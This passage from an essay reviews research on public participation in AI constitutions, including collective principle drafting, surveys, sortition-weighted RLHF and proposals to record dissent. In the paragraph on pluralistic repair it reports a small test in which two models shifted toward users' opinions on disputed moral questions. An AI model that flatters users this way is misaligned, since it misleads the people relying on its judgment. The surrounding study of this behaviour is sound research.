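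The best-known experiment with public principles is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2023. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a thousand people used Polis, an online platform for collective deliberation, to propose principles and vote on some of one another's. The researchers reduced the results to a list of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public list emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and tended to describe behaviour to encourage rather than behaviour to avoid.

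A model trained on the public constitution performed as well on standard tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias. This is good evidence that a publicly drafted constitution can work in training, but not that the participants would have preferred the resulting answers. They voted on each principle separately, so perhaps none of them accepted all 75, just as no voter in Los Angeles County had chosen the winning combination of propositions.

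OpenAI's later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), started from answers instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

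OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of those changes. The participants thus voted on something like conclusions, and researchers and a language model inferred new principles from them. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether they supported the proposed changes, and that participants judged each case without weighing principles against one another. There may also be no principle to infer, just as the majority's rulings in Kornhauser and Sager's example of three bans on speech fitted none of the judges' doctrines.

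Bell and colleagues tried to close this gap by drafting principles from the reasons annotators gave for their choices and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. The 101 people they surveyed preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for governing AI widely. The participants judged only the documents, not the answers of models trained on them.

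Public consultation has since grown much larger, but it has moved away from votes on principles. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, and Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans. In the survey, 48 per cent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64 per cent feared that people would lose their jobs to it. Such figures show what people care about, but not what an AI should do when a hope and a fear conflict. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution that the company now uses in training sets out its own vision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of randomly selected citizens to give the public a role in such documents.

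### Would people accept the answers their principles lead to?

No published study seems to have tested whether principles chosen by a group lead a model to the answers that the same people prefer. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) came closest in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used a lottery to select 145 raters from an existing collection of people's ratings of answers, so that the panel matched the US population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They then trained small language models on this panel's ratings and used the 75 public principles to compare them with models trained on all the raters' ratings. The panel's models consistently did better.

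This suggests that a more representative set of verdicts can bring a model closer to publicly chosen principles. But different people chose the principles and rated the answers, and language models judged how well the answers fitted the principles. A ranking of models also doesn't show how often principles and verdicts conflict. OpenAI may have collected more suitable data, since its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules.

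A direct test could work as follows:

1. A random sample of people vote on a list of principles and on which should take priority when they conflict. The same people also compare answers to a set of questions. Half of them start with the principles and half with the answers, in case one task influences the other.
2. Researchers train one model on the principles that won majorities and another, otherwise identical, on the comparisons.
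3. The participants compare the two models' answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote them.
4. For each participant, a language model applies only the principles that this person accepted, and the researchers check whether it picks the answers that the person chose.

The last step is necessary because the models could give different answers for two reasons. If a person's own principles don't predict that person's choices, the principles are too vague, the language model has misinterpreted them, or the person doesn't follow them. If each person's principles predict their choices well but the majority's principles don't predict the majority's choices, the cause is the discursive dilemma. The three camps on longer lives would produce this second pattern. Researchers should repeat the test with several language models as interpreters, since Clifford and colleagues found that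 models often apply the same principle differently.

### Keeping disagreement on the record

Several recent works argue that developers should show disagreement instead of averaging it away. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to combining everything into one score and removing examples on which annotators disagree, because this teaches models to imitate a consensus that does not exist. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. The models recognised the difficulty and dealt with it suitably in only 13.7 per cent of their answers. The set of prompts was small and artificial, so the figure illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

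*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that representing every view somewhere is not enough. A model that agrees with each user will express the views of all three camps in the right proportions, but no user will hear a view they don't already hold. In a small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to shift towards the user's opinion on disputed moral questions and seldom gave a good reason for doing so.

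In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a constitution that marks each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable group and concerns values rather than facts. For each contested provision, the constitution would include both the main wording and the minority's, with equal standing and a record of who proposed each. Later revisers could adopt a minority wording, as later courts sometimes adopt a dissenting opinion, and anyone could see whether the same group kept losing.

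This would be more honest than a list of winning principles, but labels on separate provisions can miss a discursive dilemma. Ten principles could each have 90 per cent support, and so look almost settled, even though nobody accepted all ten, as with the ten conditions in the workers' example. The constitution would also need to record how people combined the principles, or at least how they voted on important conclusions.

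Beltoft and colleagues let developers decide what a model does with a contested provision. The model could present the range of reasonable views, follow the main wording by default or refer the matter to a human. Presenting the range works well when someone asks a chatbot about longer lives. But a system that runs a health service has to either offer the treatment or withhold it. If it refers the decision to an official, the official will face the same contradictory votes.
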